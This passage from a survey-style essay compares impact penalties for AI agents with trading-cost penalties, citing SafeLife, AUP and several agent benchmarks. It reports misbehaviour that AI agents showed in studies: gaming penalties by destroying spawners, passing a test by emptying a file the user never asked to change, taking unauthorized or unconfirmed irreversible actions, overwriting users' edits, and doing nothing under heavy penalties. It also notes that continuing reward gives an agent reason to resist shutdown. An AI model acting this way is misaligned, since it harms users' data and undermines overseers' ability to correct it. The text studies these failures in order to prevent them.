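Tests in worlds with a few dozen states can reveal a bad design, but they provide little evidence about whether a good one works elsewhere. Exact relative reachability also quickly becomes impractical as worlds grow, because it requires comparing every pair of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. Small disturbances can spread a long way.

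The SafeLife agent walks around this grid and earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing, and many fall apart if the agent disturbs them. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have looked without the agent, and zero is a perfect score.

Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting state. In static levels, λ = 1 gave the best compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. At higher values they tended to do nothing and never finished. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing live cells at random. There the agent was penalized for changes it hadn't caused. It learned to destroy the spawners so that no new cells could appear, which is the sushi problem in an environment that nobody had designed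 to show it.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a world with billions of states, where they needed an auxiliary goal that a network could learn. The agent first took 100,000 random steps, and a second network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. Raising that number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could raise the number from different situations, and 3.9 million steps learning the actual task with the AUP penalty. During this last phase, the researchers gradually raised the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.001 to 0.1, because with a large weight from the start, the agent would learn to do nothing before it had learned the task.

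The penalized agent was compared with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, usually on four sets of eight levels with five runs per set.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
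| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

AUP's most impressive result was on the spawner task, where it earned more reward than the agent without a penalty and did less than half the damage. An agent trained with the simple starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on that task. On the static tasks, the simple penalty was competitive with AUP. It led to fewer side effects than AUP when the agent was removing red cells and when it was building among many green ones, but it also led to less reward.

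The 28% may not be typical. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and in a separate set of experiments on the easiest task, the same settings left 52% of the side effects. Their appendix suggests the two figures differ because results varied a lot with the randomly generated levels. When every run took place in a new level, the best settings cut side effects by only about 22%, though without losing any reward.

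In the same experiments, only a narrow range of weights was useful. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but it also cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At a λ of 5, both were zero because the agent had stopped moving. Adding more auxiliary goals did not help either. With eight, the agent earned almost no reward. This surprised the researchers, because extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds without hurting performance. They could not explain why one goal worked so well.

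These agents were tiny by current standards, and a full training run with the penalty took eight hours on a single graphics processor. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife but moved the penalty into a separate safety agent, trained on the environment's side-effect signal. The safety agent could then guide agents on other tasks. With this method, restraint doesn't have to be trained from scratch for each task, but the method needs an environment that reports side effects, and most do not.

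### When inaction is a bad comparison

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues described what they thought impact penalties still lacked, and several of their objections concern the baseline. The inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but an agent that stops steering a car on a highway will crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which at every moment compares the agent's action with letting go of the wheel. Wainwright and Eckersley worried that such an agent might decide that letting go is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues noticed the opposite danger. If the baseline is a crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

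Inaction is still the typical baseline in work on side effects, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which also discusses an alternative that Kosoy proposed in 2021 as a standard for judging performance. Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to a human, and its performance is compared with how well things would go if it always did. This baseline makes more sense than inaction for the car, provided a human is ready to drive. It would be harder to use for an agent that works overnight because no human is available.

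Offsetting is more complicated than the example of the vase on the belt suggested, because an agent sometimes ought to undo what it did. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't recover any of that penalty. A baseline of inaction from the start would reward the agent for closing the door, but also for putting a rescued vase back on the belt.

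*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later, and uses a baseline to exclude losses that the agent didn't cause. It leaves open how to choose that baseline. It handles the door by allowing all offsetting and continuing to reward the agent for as long as the finished task stays finished. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps being rewarded for finished work has a reason to resist being switched off. They would prefer a causal model that separates the consequences of the task, such as an intact vase, from mere means to it, such as an open door. This seems workable for a task with a clear end point, but they had no version for open-ended tasks.

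Rollouts create a separate problem because the simulated agent stands still after the action being evaluated. If that action is a jump, the simulation shows a fall because the agent can't plan its landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest having the simulated agent follow its actual policy instead.

Their last objection to these baselines is about chaotic worlds. If an agent's every movement slightly changes next month's weather, the world with the agent soon differs from the world without it in countless ways, nearly all harmless. A penalty that counts these differences will stop the agent from moving, and a weight low enough to let it move may also let real damage through. They suggest comparing probabilities instead of two particular histories, because a walk across the room changes next month's weather but hardly changes the chance of a storm.

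### Setting the penalty weight

Armstrong and Levinstein, who wrote one of the first papers on low-impact AI in 2017, warned that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. A common method is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that a single reduction can skip the useful range and turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. In the small grid, lowering λ from 4 to 0.4 in one step would do this.

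This is the problem on which recent work has made the most progress. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents and let the weight adjust itself. The agent proposes several actions, and a group of overseers scores each of them. An overseer can be a smaller language model or a simple rule. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone. After each action, the system checks whether something bad happened and updates the weight:

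new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss runs from 0 to 1, the target is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5% and an η of 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation, so the long-run violation rate ends up near 5%. Overman and Bayati tested this on programming tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent, and on text adventure games that track unethical choices. In both, the violation rates came close to the targets.

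Instead of guessing λ, the designer can choose an acceptable violation rate, which is much easier to think about. But the method learns from harm that has already happened, so it suits frequent small violations better than a single disaster. It also has to be able to detect harm, and the default action has to be safe, because the agent falls back on it whenever λ gets high.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids the trade-off by ranking five separate scores for the agent. A version of the AUP penalty comes fourth, just above the task itself, and the gap between the weights is so large that no possible task reward can make up for a significant impact. The paper supports this with proofs rather than experiments. The ranking gives up the flexibility that made a penalty attractive in the omelette example, where a large enough reward was supposed to justify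 breaking eggs. In the one-step version of the theory, inaction leaves the world exactly as it was, so the calculation can't account for changes that happen without the agent, such as a customer eating the sushi in the meantime.

### Which changes are bad

Even with a perfect baseline and weight, the penalty would measure the size of a change, not whether anyone minds it. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more harmless oxygen. No value of λ corrects this, because the measure ranks the two reactions in the wrong order. The same penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if that cost nothing.

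AUP can take values into account if the designer picks auxiliary goals that reflect them, but then the designer must again specify what matters. Overman and Bayati's method leaves that judgment to the overseers, who can distinguish toxic waste from oxygen. But its formula penalizes the absolute difference from the default, so an action the overseers consider far better than doing nothing receives the same penalty as one they consider equally far worse.

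Much of the newer work on language-model agents specifies the unwanted changes directly instead of using a general measure of side effects. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do each other favors that can harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favors lowered their share from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases designed as traps, but it also made the agents a little less helpful, granting 70.5% of favors instead of 77.5%. An automatic check that traced broken tests back to the code responsible lowered the harmful share to 20.7%, while the agents granted 87% of favors. For these agents, information about what their earlier edits had broken was at least as useful as a penalty.

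*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the baseline with a list of permissions. Each of its 201 office tasks specifies which changes the user has authorized, and any other change to an email, calendar or ticket counts as a side effect. Nobody has to simulate a world without the agent, and chaotic dynamics don't matter. Across eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change. The rate was 12.8% among runs counted as meeting the user's goal, but these include runs of 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous and the right response is to ask a question. Those tasks have no goal to check, so the benchmark automatically counts them as successes. Without them, the rate falls to 4.1%.

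*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool by whether it only reads data, makes a change that the agent can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipients will have read it. The labels provide some of the same information as relative reachability without any computation, but a deletion tool has the same label whether it deletes a draft or the only copy of a contract. When Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on these tools, nearly all of the improvement came from examples of good behavior. Further training to suppress specific mistakes added no measurable improvement.

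Labels and permissions depend on somebody writing them in advance, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. A permission list is manageable for 201 office tasks with known contents, but much harder to write for an agent with access to a whole computer, because the designer can't foresee every file whose loss would matter to somebody. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests for harms that nobody has listed by measuring whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals not mentioned in their instructions.

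## What the two penalties measure

Like a turnover penalty, a penalty on an AI agent's changes to the world subtracts from the reward a weight times the amount of change from a baseline. But the two penalties measure different kinds of change, so a designer can't simply copy a turnover penalty into an AI agent. Turnover is a good stand-in for the cost of trading because each dollar traded costs roughly the same. The number of changes an agent makes is a poor guide to the harm it does, because one deletion can do more harm than a thousand edits.

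In their review of impact penalties, Lindner and colleagues mention a trading agent only in passing, as a system that designers can test on past data. The comparison between the two penalties is therefore mostly an inference from the penalties' formulas, but the experimental results come from the named sources.

### Drifted weights as a baseline

The baseline for turnover is the drifted weights. They reflect all the model's trades except the latest, so Krakovna and colleagues would call them a stepwise inaction baseline.

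The other two baselines also have trading counterparts, which fail in similar ways. The day-to-day comparison that Khubiyev and colleagues use amounts to a starting-state baseline that resets every day. It gives the model an incentive to undo price movements it didn't cause, much as the agent in the sushi world had an incentive to take the dish from the customer.

Suppose a model begins in cash, puts 30% of its money into a fund and holds it for 100 days while prices stay flat. Counting only the trade in the fund, the penalty relative to the drifted baseline is 0.30, applied once. Relative to a baseline of inaction since the start, the penalty is 0.30 every day, or 30 in total, and the model could stop it by selling. The same incentive led a gridworld agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

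A trading firm can also compute its baseline far more easily than the designer of an AI agent can. Schneider and Kuhn need only the old portfolio weights and the asset returns, which are on record by the time the model trades. The designer of an AI agent usually has to simulate or estimate what would have happened without the action. The trading shortcut assumes prices would have moved the same way without the model's trades, which is reasonable for a small investor but wrong for a very large one.

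### Actions and their effects

In a trading model, the action and the change it makes are almost the same thing. The policy outputs new portfolio weights, and their distance from the drifted weights is both the size of the trade and the turnover that the penalty applies to. A trade twice as large produces twice the turnover, but the effect of a computer command isn't proportional to the size of the command.

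*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how small a harmful action can be. The user wanted a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines, and doesn't add the same content again on a second run. The agent met the last requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to change. This took one short line of code, and the script passed the test for the task. A penalty on the number of commands would be almost the same for this script as for a harmless one.

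Each of the benchmark's 150 tasks has a test that checks the final files and settings for a particular harm. Recent agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm. The rate of harm in ordinary use is probably much lower, because Chen and colleagues searched for wordings that led an agent to cause harm and kept only the tasks where one had done so.

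Another way to judge an AI agent is by its actions, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does with its list of permitted changes. Looking only at the final state could miss some violations. For example, a task may look finished even if the agent forwarded one of two emails with the same subject without asking which one the user meant. About half of the runs with violations included a violation that people outside the workspace could see.

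Like turnover, this measure is based on what the agent did, not on how serious the consequences were. An unrequested comment on a ticket counts as a violation, and so does cancelling a whole series of meetings without being asked. Unlike turnover, it excludes actions the user wanted. A turnover penalty applies to good trades as well as bad ones, since both incur fees.

### The route and the result

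A model that buys a share and then sells it ends with nearly the same portfolio, but its turnover correctly includes both trades, because the broker charges for each.

*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) studies distance-impact penalties, which are based on a measure of distance between states. It proves that the size of such a penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment, regardless of the route the agent took. In the paper's gridworld tests, these penalties prevented side effects while still letting the agent complete its task.

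A simple way to get this property is to penalize the agent when its distance from the baseline grows and reward it by the same amount when the distance shrinks. Suppose the agent starts at the baseline, and its distance after each of four steps is 1, 3, 2 and 0. The penalties are 1, 2, −1 and −2, which sum to zero if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, unlike a broker's fees, which are not refunded when a trader reverses a trade.

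Refunds can encourage useful offsetting, such as closing a door, but also harmful offsetting that undoes the task. A baseline of inaction from the start can do the same.

Some impact penalties depend on the route. With a stepwise baseline, each action gets its own penalty and the penalties add up, as they do for turnover. In the small grid from the previous section, AUP penalized the agent for walking around the vase, and it would penalize the walk back too. Relative reachability with no discount for slow routes would penalize neither walk.

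### Two agents and six files

Suppose a folder contains six files. One agent moves all six to a second folder and then moves them back, making 12 changes but leaving both folders as they started. Another agent deletes one file that has no backup, making a single permanent change.

To score the two by reachable states, suppose that each file can be in the first folder, in the second folder or gone. Six files with three possibilities each give 3⁶ = 729 states. While all the files exist, an agent can reach all of these states, so moving files removes none. Deleting a file for good leaves only the 3⁵ = 243 states without it, which removes 486 of the 729, or 0.67 of them.

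| Measure | Six files moved out and back | One file deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 12 | 1 |
| Files that differ at the end | 0 | 1 |
| Share of states no longer reachable | 0 | 0.67 |

The first agent is twelve times worse than the second by number of changes. By the other two measures, only the second agent did anything wrong. Changing the penalty weight can't reverse the ranking in the first row, because the weight multiplies both numbers. If these two ways of finishing a task earned the same reward, any penalty on the number of changes would make an agent delete the file.

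The same count would be right for a portfolio. A model that buys six shares, each for 1% of the portfolio, and then sells them all has a turnover of 12% from those trades. At a cost rate of 0.1%, it has spent about 0.012% of the portfolio and owns the same shares as before. Moving a file out and back uses almost no resources by comparison.

An ordinary portfolio also has no real equivalent of the deleted file, because a model can usually buy back what it sold. *Revisable by Design* (2026) lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible, alongside the deletion of unique data without a backup. The parties can't undo the transaction itself, but an opposite trade restores the position for another fee and any change in price. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) has a separate class for actions that can be reversed except for a limited difference that the user accepts. A trade in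 a frequently traded share seems to fit that class better.

Relative reachability ranks the two agents correctly, but the first deletion accounts for two-thirds of the penalty for destroying all six files. Deleting one file gives a loss of 0.67, deleting a second brings the total to 0.89, and deleting all six brings it to 0.999. An agent that has already deleted one file therefore has much less reason to spare the rest. The loss is also 0.67 whether the first file is empty or contains the only copy of a contract.

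*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measures lost options in a more practical way. It tests whether agents damage correct work when a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. Each task has a fixed set of later events, and the harm score is the share of these that fail when the researchers replay them on the final state. Deleting the empty file doesn't raise the score if no later event needs it, while deleting the contract makes every event that needs it fail. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the later events in advance.

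### What a score of zero leaves out

The agent that moved the files scores zero on two of the measures, but that score is accurate only if nobody needed the files in the meantime. A program that looked for a file while it was in the wrong folder would have failed, and the final state might not show this. Counting changes at least records that the agent made twelve changes, each of which could have gone wrong.

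Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, and the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without help. The third condition is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The moved files meet the third condition if the folders are private, but might not if a customer was downloading from one of them.

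The experiments show how restoring the starting state can do damage. In one set, a colleague edited a text file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back exactly the original contents and wiped out the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. In another test, the agent created a database table and someone later added a row. Dropping the table made the database look as it had before the agent started, but also erased the row.

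Both restorations score zero against the starting state. The choice of baseline matters even more in the database case, where comparing the result with inaction since the start would also miss the damage, because without the agent there would have been no table and so no row to lose. A stepwise baseline would catch it, because the table and the row would still be there if the agent had skipped only the last action.

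### Money and units

A trading cost is an amount of money, so a designer can check the cost rate against the broker's records. The designer can't tell from records alone that an impact penalty was too low, because someone first has to decide how many points of task reward an intact vase is worth.

Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight of an impact penalty often has to both express how much the designer cares about side effects and convert the units of those effects into units of reward. Relative reachability and AUP partly avoid this problem because they already express change as a difference in value. But the size of their penalties can still depend on arbitrary choices in how the designer describes the world.

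The small grid shows this for relative reachability. Breaking the vase made 5 of 11 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.45. Suppose the description also records whether the vase fell to the left or the right, and that the agent can cause either. There are then five states with the vase intact and twelve with it broken. Once the vase has fallen one way, the agent can no longer reach the five intact states or the six where it fell the other way, so the penalty rises to 11/17, or 0.65, even though the damage to the vase is the same.

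A physical unit would not solve the problem by itself. *Worrying about the Vase* considers measuring impact by how far particles have moved, but objects that random events throughout the universe would dominate the total and that the measure would penalize saving a vase as much as breaking one. Money works well as a unit for trading because the investor cares about it and each trade uses up a known amount.

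### Who bears the cost

Trading costs reduce the investor's own return. Training a model on returns after costs therefore discourages trading, even if the designer adds no preference for low turnover. Side effects mostly fall on other people, so they affect the agent's reward only if the designer includes them in the objective.

*HarvestBench* provides some evidence of how much this matters for language models. The models drive tractors in a simulated harvest, and when something blocks the route, they choose whether to drive over it or go around. A tractor that hits a rock loses 10 units of fuel and gets dented. A tractor that drives over an animal loses nothing, while going around usually takes 2 units of fuel, and the tank holds more than enough for the whole job.

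All nine models avoided almost every rock. When their instructions didn't mention morality, the six reasoning models drove over more than 84% of the animals they met. When the instructions listed morality as one of three things the team would be scored on, five of the six drove over fewer than 6%. But the effect was fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18%.

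These models responded to written instructions, so the experiment can't show what a penalty during training would have done. It does suggest that an agent can manage harm to itself very competently and still ignore harm to others that is just as easy to see. Trading costs likewise fall on the agent, while side effects fall on others.

### Market impact as a parallel

In finance, the price movement that a large order causes is closer to a side effect than turnover is. Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, define this market impact as the actual price path minus the path the price would have taken without the trade. Like an impact penalty, this definition measures effects against a baseline of inaction.

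Like other side effects, market impact can fade or last. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) distinguishes a transient part, which decays to zero after the order is complete, from a permanent part, which stays in the price. The paper measures both by simulating the market with and without the order.

Unlike most side effects, market impact also comes in convenient units. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested a common formula on 178 days of trading in Apple shares:

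price move / daily volatility = c × √(order size / daily volume)

After a correction for bias, c was 0.34. If the share's daily volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume would then move the price by about 0.07%, and an order four times as large would move it twice as far. By this law, doubling an order multiplies its cost by about 2.8, compared with four in the simpler model behind quadratic charges. The study reconstructed the large orders from anonymous data, without broker labels to show which trades belonged together.

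### Where the parallel breaks down

The baseline is hard to establish here too, because nobody observes the price that would have occurred without the trade. *Price Impact* (2009) notes that traders may buy because they correctly expect a rise, so their buying didn't necessarily cause the increase that follows. Thumm and Chen built a simulated market where hidden information drives both the orders and the price. When the information had a strong effect on the price, a standard estimate of market impact was up to 68% too high. In their model, no amount of market data is enough to recover the true impact without further assumptions.

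Broker records show only part of the trading cost. They include the commission and the price the investor paid, but not how much the investor's own trading moved that price.

In a simulator, researchers can rerun the same random events with and without the order. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) makes the general point that subtracting one price path from another is meaningful only after somebody specifies how the two are linked. The same issue arises for an AI agent in a chaotic world. The comparison is easier for a coding agent in a sandbox than for a trader, because the agent's designer can often copy the files and run them with and without the agent's change, but this isn't possible for an email that a customer has already read.

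Market impact also creates a problem for the drifted-weights baseline. If a fund's purchase on Monday is still pushing the price up on Tuesday, Tuesday's drifted weights include the fund's own influence as part of the market, because they are calculated from the actual price. The stepwise baseline failed in the example of the vase on the conveyor belt for the same reason.

*SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* addresses this by including market impact in the model. Its impact formula covers a trade's immediate and lasting effects, its effect on the prices of other assets, and the fading effects of past trades. The paper ties the formula's parameters to observable quantities such as trading volume and volatility. Under this formula, a trader might not want to minimize market impact. When the fund buys more of a share it already owns, the rising price can increase the expected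 return on its existing holding, which the objective counts as a gain.

The trader still bears much of the harm from market impact. As *Price Impact* explains, a second purchase is on average more expensive than the first because the first one raised the price. Other investors who need to buy that day also pay more, and the model's objective doesn't account for their loss. For them, the price movement is a side effect in the full sense, but it changes only a single number, which later trading can reverse. A model of market impact has no term for irreversible losses, such as the loss of a file that somebody needed and can't recover.

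## The case for training the penalty into the agent

The main argument for training restraint into an agent is that training can change the agent's plans, while an outside limit can only block its actions. If an order limit stops a trade, the trading model still has the same plan, minus the trade. A model trained with the cost of trading in its objective may have had a different plan from the start. The same argument applies to coding agents. A second argument is that a limit works only where somebody thought to set one, while a learned habit of leaving other people's things alone might carry over to situations nobody foresaw.

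OpenAI treats alignment as the main way to prevent misbehavior, which fits this argument. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of the model's underlying alignment, "There is no substitute for this." Part of the training uses varied examples of how OpenAI's written principles apply in practice. OpenAI also lowers the reward when the model cheats or takes unauthorized actions during training tasks. This isn't strictly an impact penalty, because it depends on whether the agent had permission to act, not on how much the action changed, but it discourages the unwanted behavior in the same way.

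### How costs change a plan

Suppose a model can buy one of two shares, and that buying a share and selling it later costs 1.2% of the amount invested. The fast share should gain 1% next month and nothing afterwards. The slow share should gain 0.5% a month for six months.

A model that ignores trading costs and ranks shares by next month's return buys the fast share and loses 0.2% after costs. A check between the model and the market could prevent this by rejecting any trade that won't cover its cost within a month. But it would also reject the slow share, so the model would stay in cash and earn nothing. A model trained on six months of returns after costs can learn to buy the slow share and hold it, which earns 3% before costs and 1.8% after.

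Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, found something similar in share prices from 1981 to 2020. A method that ignored trading costs had a Sharpe ratio of about 2 before costs, but for a large investor it traded so much that it lost money after them. It relied heavily on short-term reversal, the tendency of shares that fell last month to recover this month, which points to different shares every month. It did so particularly among small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

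Jensen and colleagues then compared their method with a stronger two-stage alternative. In the first stage, a model forecasts next month's returns without regard to costs. In the second, a separate calculation accounts for costs when it picks the portfolio. They gave this alternative extra settings and tuned them to improve its results. Their own method learns the portfolio weights directly, using an objective that already includes costs, and its Sharpe ratio after costs was roughly 20% higher.

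The rival's second stage reduced turnover, but it started from forecasts dominated by short-lived signals. When the objective included costs from the start, the most important signals were value (whether a share is cheap relative to the company's accounts) and quality (roughly, whether the company is sound and profitable). Those usually change slowly, so a portfolio based on them can too.

This is the best evidence from trading that including a cost in the objective changes what a model looks for, as well as how much it trades. It isn't a clean test of training against later correction, because Jensen and colleagues' method also looks more than one month ahead. A two-stage method with good forecasts for every future month might close part of the gap. Jensen and colleagues considered that approach but thought it would need either enormous computing power or serious compromises.

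### What cost-aware training gains and loses

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Optimizing portfolio weights with machine learning*, trained networks to choose positions in thousands of American shares and tested them on the years 1987 to 2021. Monthly turnover was 52.5% when the training objective included a flat trading cost of 0.5%, and more than 70% when it included no trading cost. Both figures are half the turnover summed over all assets.

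The drop in turnover made only a small difference to performance. The Sharpe ratio after costs was 3.34 for the cost-aware network and 3.24 for the best cost-blind one. Lower turnover saved about 0.19 percentage points a month, but returns were slightly more volatile. Yuan and Zhang also made two other changes to the cost-aware network. They gave it up to a year of past signals, which helped it infer what it already held, and trained it on only the most recent 30 years of data. The small gain may therefore not come entirely from including costs in the objective.

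The choice of objective mattered a great deal in another test, where large orders were assumed to move prices. The portfolio held $1 billion in shares and another $1 billion in short positions, and an order for 10% of a stock's monthly trading volume moved its price by 2%.

| Cost in the training objective | Average monthly cost | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20% | 0.26 |
| Flat 0.5% of each trade | 2.64% | 0.88 |
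| Rises with the order's share of market volume | 0.25% | 1.95 |

The two cost-aware networks in the table had the same design and inputs, so comparing them with each other is cleaner than comparing either with the cost-blind network. The network trained on a flat cost traded less in general but apparently did not learn to avoid the thinly traded shares in which its orders were most expensive. An AI agent trained with a penalty on the number of edits could fail in the same way, making fewer edits overall without making fewer dangerous ones.

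Other studies have found that cost-aware training makes little difference, or makes things worse. *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (Pollok and Robik, 2026) compared an LSTM, a network that reads data in sequence and carries a memory forward, with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Both traded sixteen heavily traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. When neither network initially had costs in its objective, the LSTM turned over 17% of its portfolio a day and the transformer 2%.

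Before costs, the LSTM and the transformer had similar Sharpe ratios, 0.50 and 0.55. At a cost of 0.02% of each trade, the LSTM fell to 0.33 and the transformer to 0.54. At 0.10%, the LSTM lost money and the transformer was still at 0.50. Pollok and Robik then added a turnover penalty to the objective. The LSTM traded less, but its results did not improve enough to change the ranking. The transformer was already trading so little that the penalty held it back, and they preferred the version trained without one.

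The paper gives no figures for the penalized networks, so it is hard to judge how much the penalty helped or hurt. The transformer also barely beat a simple equal split among the sixteen contracts, 0.55 to 0.52 before costs. But the two networks differed greatly in turnover, because of their design rather than any penalty.

The options-trading experiments of Tan and colleagues were even less favorable. They trained five networks with and without trading costs in the objective and tested them at a range of costs. At every cost up to 0.5%, all five did better without cost-aware training. At 0.5%, their basic network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.46 when trained without costs and 1.35 when trained with them. Cost-aware training helped only at 1%, the highest cost they tried, and only for three of the five networks.

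Cost-aware training made the basic network less sensitive to costs. As the cost rose from zero to 1%, the basic network's Sharpe ratio fell by 1.32, while that of its cost-aware version fell by 0.97. But the cost-aware version's Sharpe ratio was so much lower at zero cost that it would have caught up only at a cost of about 0.8%, possibly because Tan and colleagues trained it with a fixed cost. If they set that cost high, the penalty would have been too heavy for the tests with lower costs.

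Cost-aware training seems to help most when trading is expensive and some trades cost far more than others. When costs are small relative to the available profit, or when the network already trades little, a penalty mostly removes trades that were worth making. Side effects look more like the cases where training helps, because a few actions do most of the harm. But to train a policy that avoids those actions, the designer needs a reward that distinguishes them from the rest.

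### Training coding agents to protect users' work

A coding agent often works in a folder that its user is editing at the same time. The agent edits some files, runs a test, and then finds that one of the files has changed since. If it treats the change as an error and restores its own version, it destroys the user's edits.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex for this situation by rewarding it for leaving a simulated user's conflicting edits alone. The company also added instructions to the Codex program for the agent to sort out conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

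This setup avoids several problems with general impact penalties. The training system can record exactly which edits the simulated user made, so designers don't have to estimate what the folder would have looked like without the agent. They also don't have to list the files that matter. If the edits vary between practice runs, the agent can't earn the reward by memorizing which files to avoid, and has to learn something more general about changes it didn't make.

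OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has scores for four successive models on three measures. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves the user's work | Reverts perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The training looks like a success on the first measure. If the scores are success rates, GPT-5.3-Codex cut the failure rate from 24% to 12%. On the other two measures, it did worse than the model it replaced.

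OpenAI doesn't define these two measures, but they appear to come from a harder test in which the agent, after a long session, has to undo its own changes and leave the user's alone. GPT-5.3-Codex had learned that reverting the user's edits loses reward. That helps while it is writing a program, but it may not help much when the task is to revert changes and the agent has to work out which ones were its own.

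OpenAI later trained its agents for this case too, by having them undo their own changes after long sessions in which they also had to protect a simulated user's work. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, the score for perfect reversion rose from 0.18 to 0.52, but the score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. OpenAI chose difficult sessions for this test, so agents probably fail much less often in ordinary use. The four models also differ in many ways besides this training, and without a version of GPT-5.3-Codex trained without it, nobody can say how much of any change the training caused.

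A supporter of trained restraint could cite the scores as evidence that the method works, because OpenAI found a failure, trained against it, and the failure became less common. That is fair, but it weakens the argument from coverage. If every new kind of mistake needs its own training, somebody has to think of the mistake first, which is also the drawback of writing rules.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tools

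Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether learned restraint carries over to new situations. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of good behavior with eighteen office tools, in which the agent always asked the user before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. In a test of 498 tasks, the model took 94 such actions without asking before training and none afterward. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

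The trained model then had to use seventeen online shopping tools it had never seen. The written instructions were the same, including the rule to confirm anything irreversible. In 547 tasks, the untrained model made 7 payments, cancellations or refunds without asking. The trained one made between 24 and 37, depending on which public examples had gone into the training data. Its overall success rate still went up, because it had become better at using tools generally. But when the task was to buy something, success fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, and a common failure was paying without asking. If the user then objected to how the agent had worded its answer, it sometimes paid again.

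The trained model seems to have learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych had labelled the irreversible tools, but the model could not see the labels during this training. When they showed it the labels and varied the names of the office tools, unconfirmed shopping actions fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

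In another attempt, they taught the model to decline a request when it lacked the necessary tool. It became better at not replying to emails that didn't exist, but its unconfirmed actions on the shopping tasks rose to 42. It made fewer tool calls and also asked less often, "as if 'decline' had generalised to 'do less'". The same training reduced tool use by a different small model, Falcon3-3B, from 6.2 calls per task to 0.01 on the shopping tasks. An impact penalty with too much weight causes the same failure, although this training did not penalise change.

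One method did make Qwen3-4B more careful with the shopping tools. It trains on pairs of actions, one good and one bad, and raises the probability of the good action relative to the bad one. Unconfirmed shopping actions fell to 5, compared with 24 for a control given the same amount of extra training without the bad examples. But the success rate was 16.6 percentage points lower than the control's.

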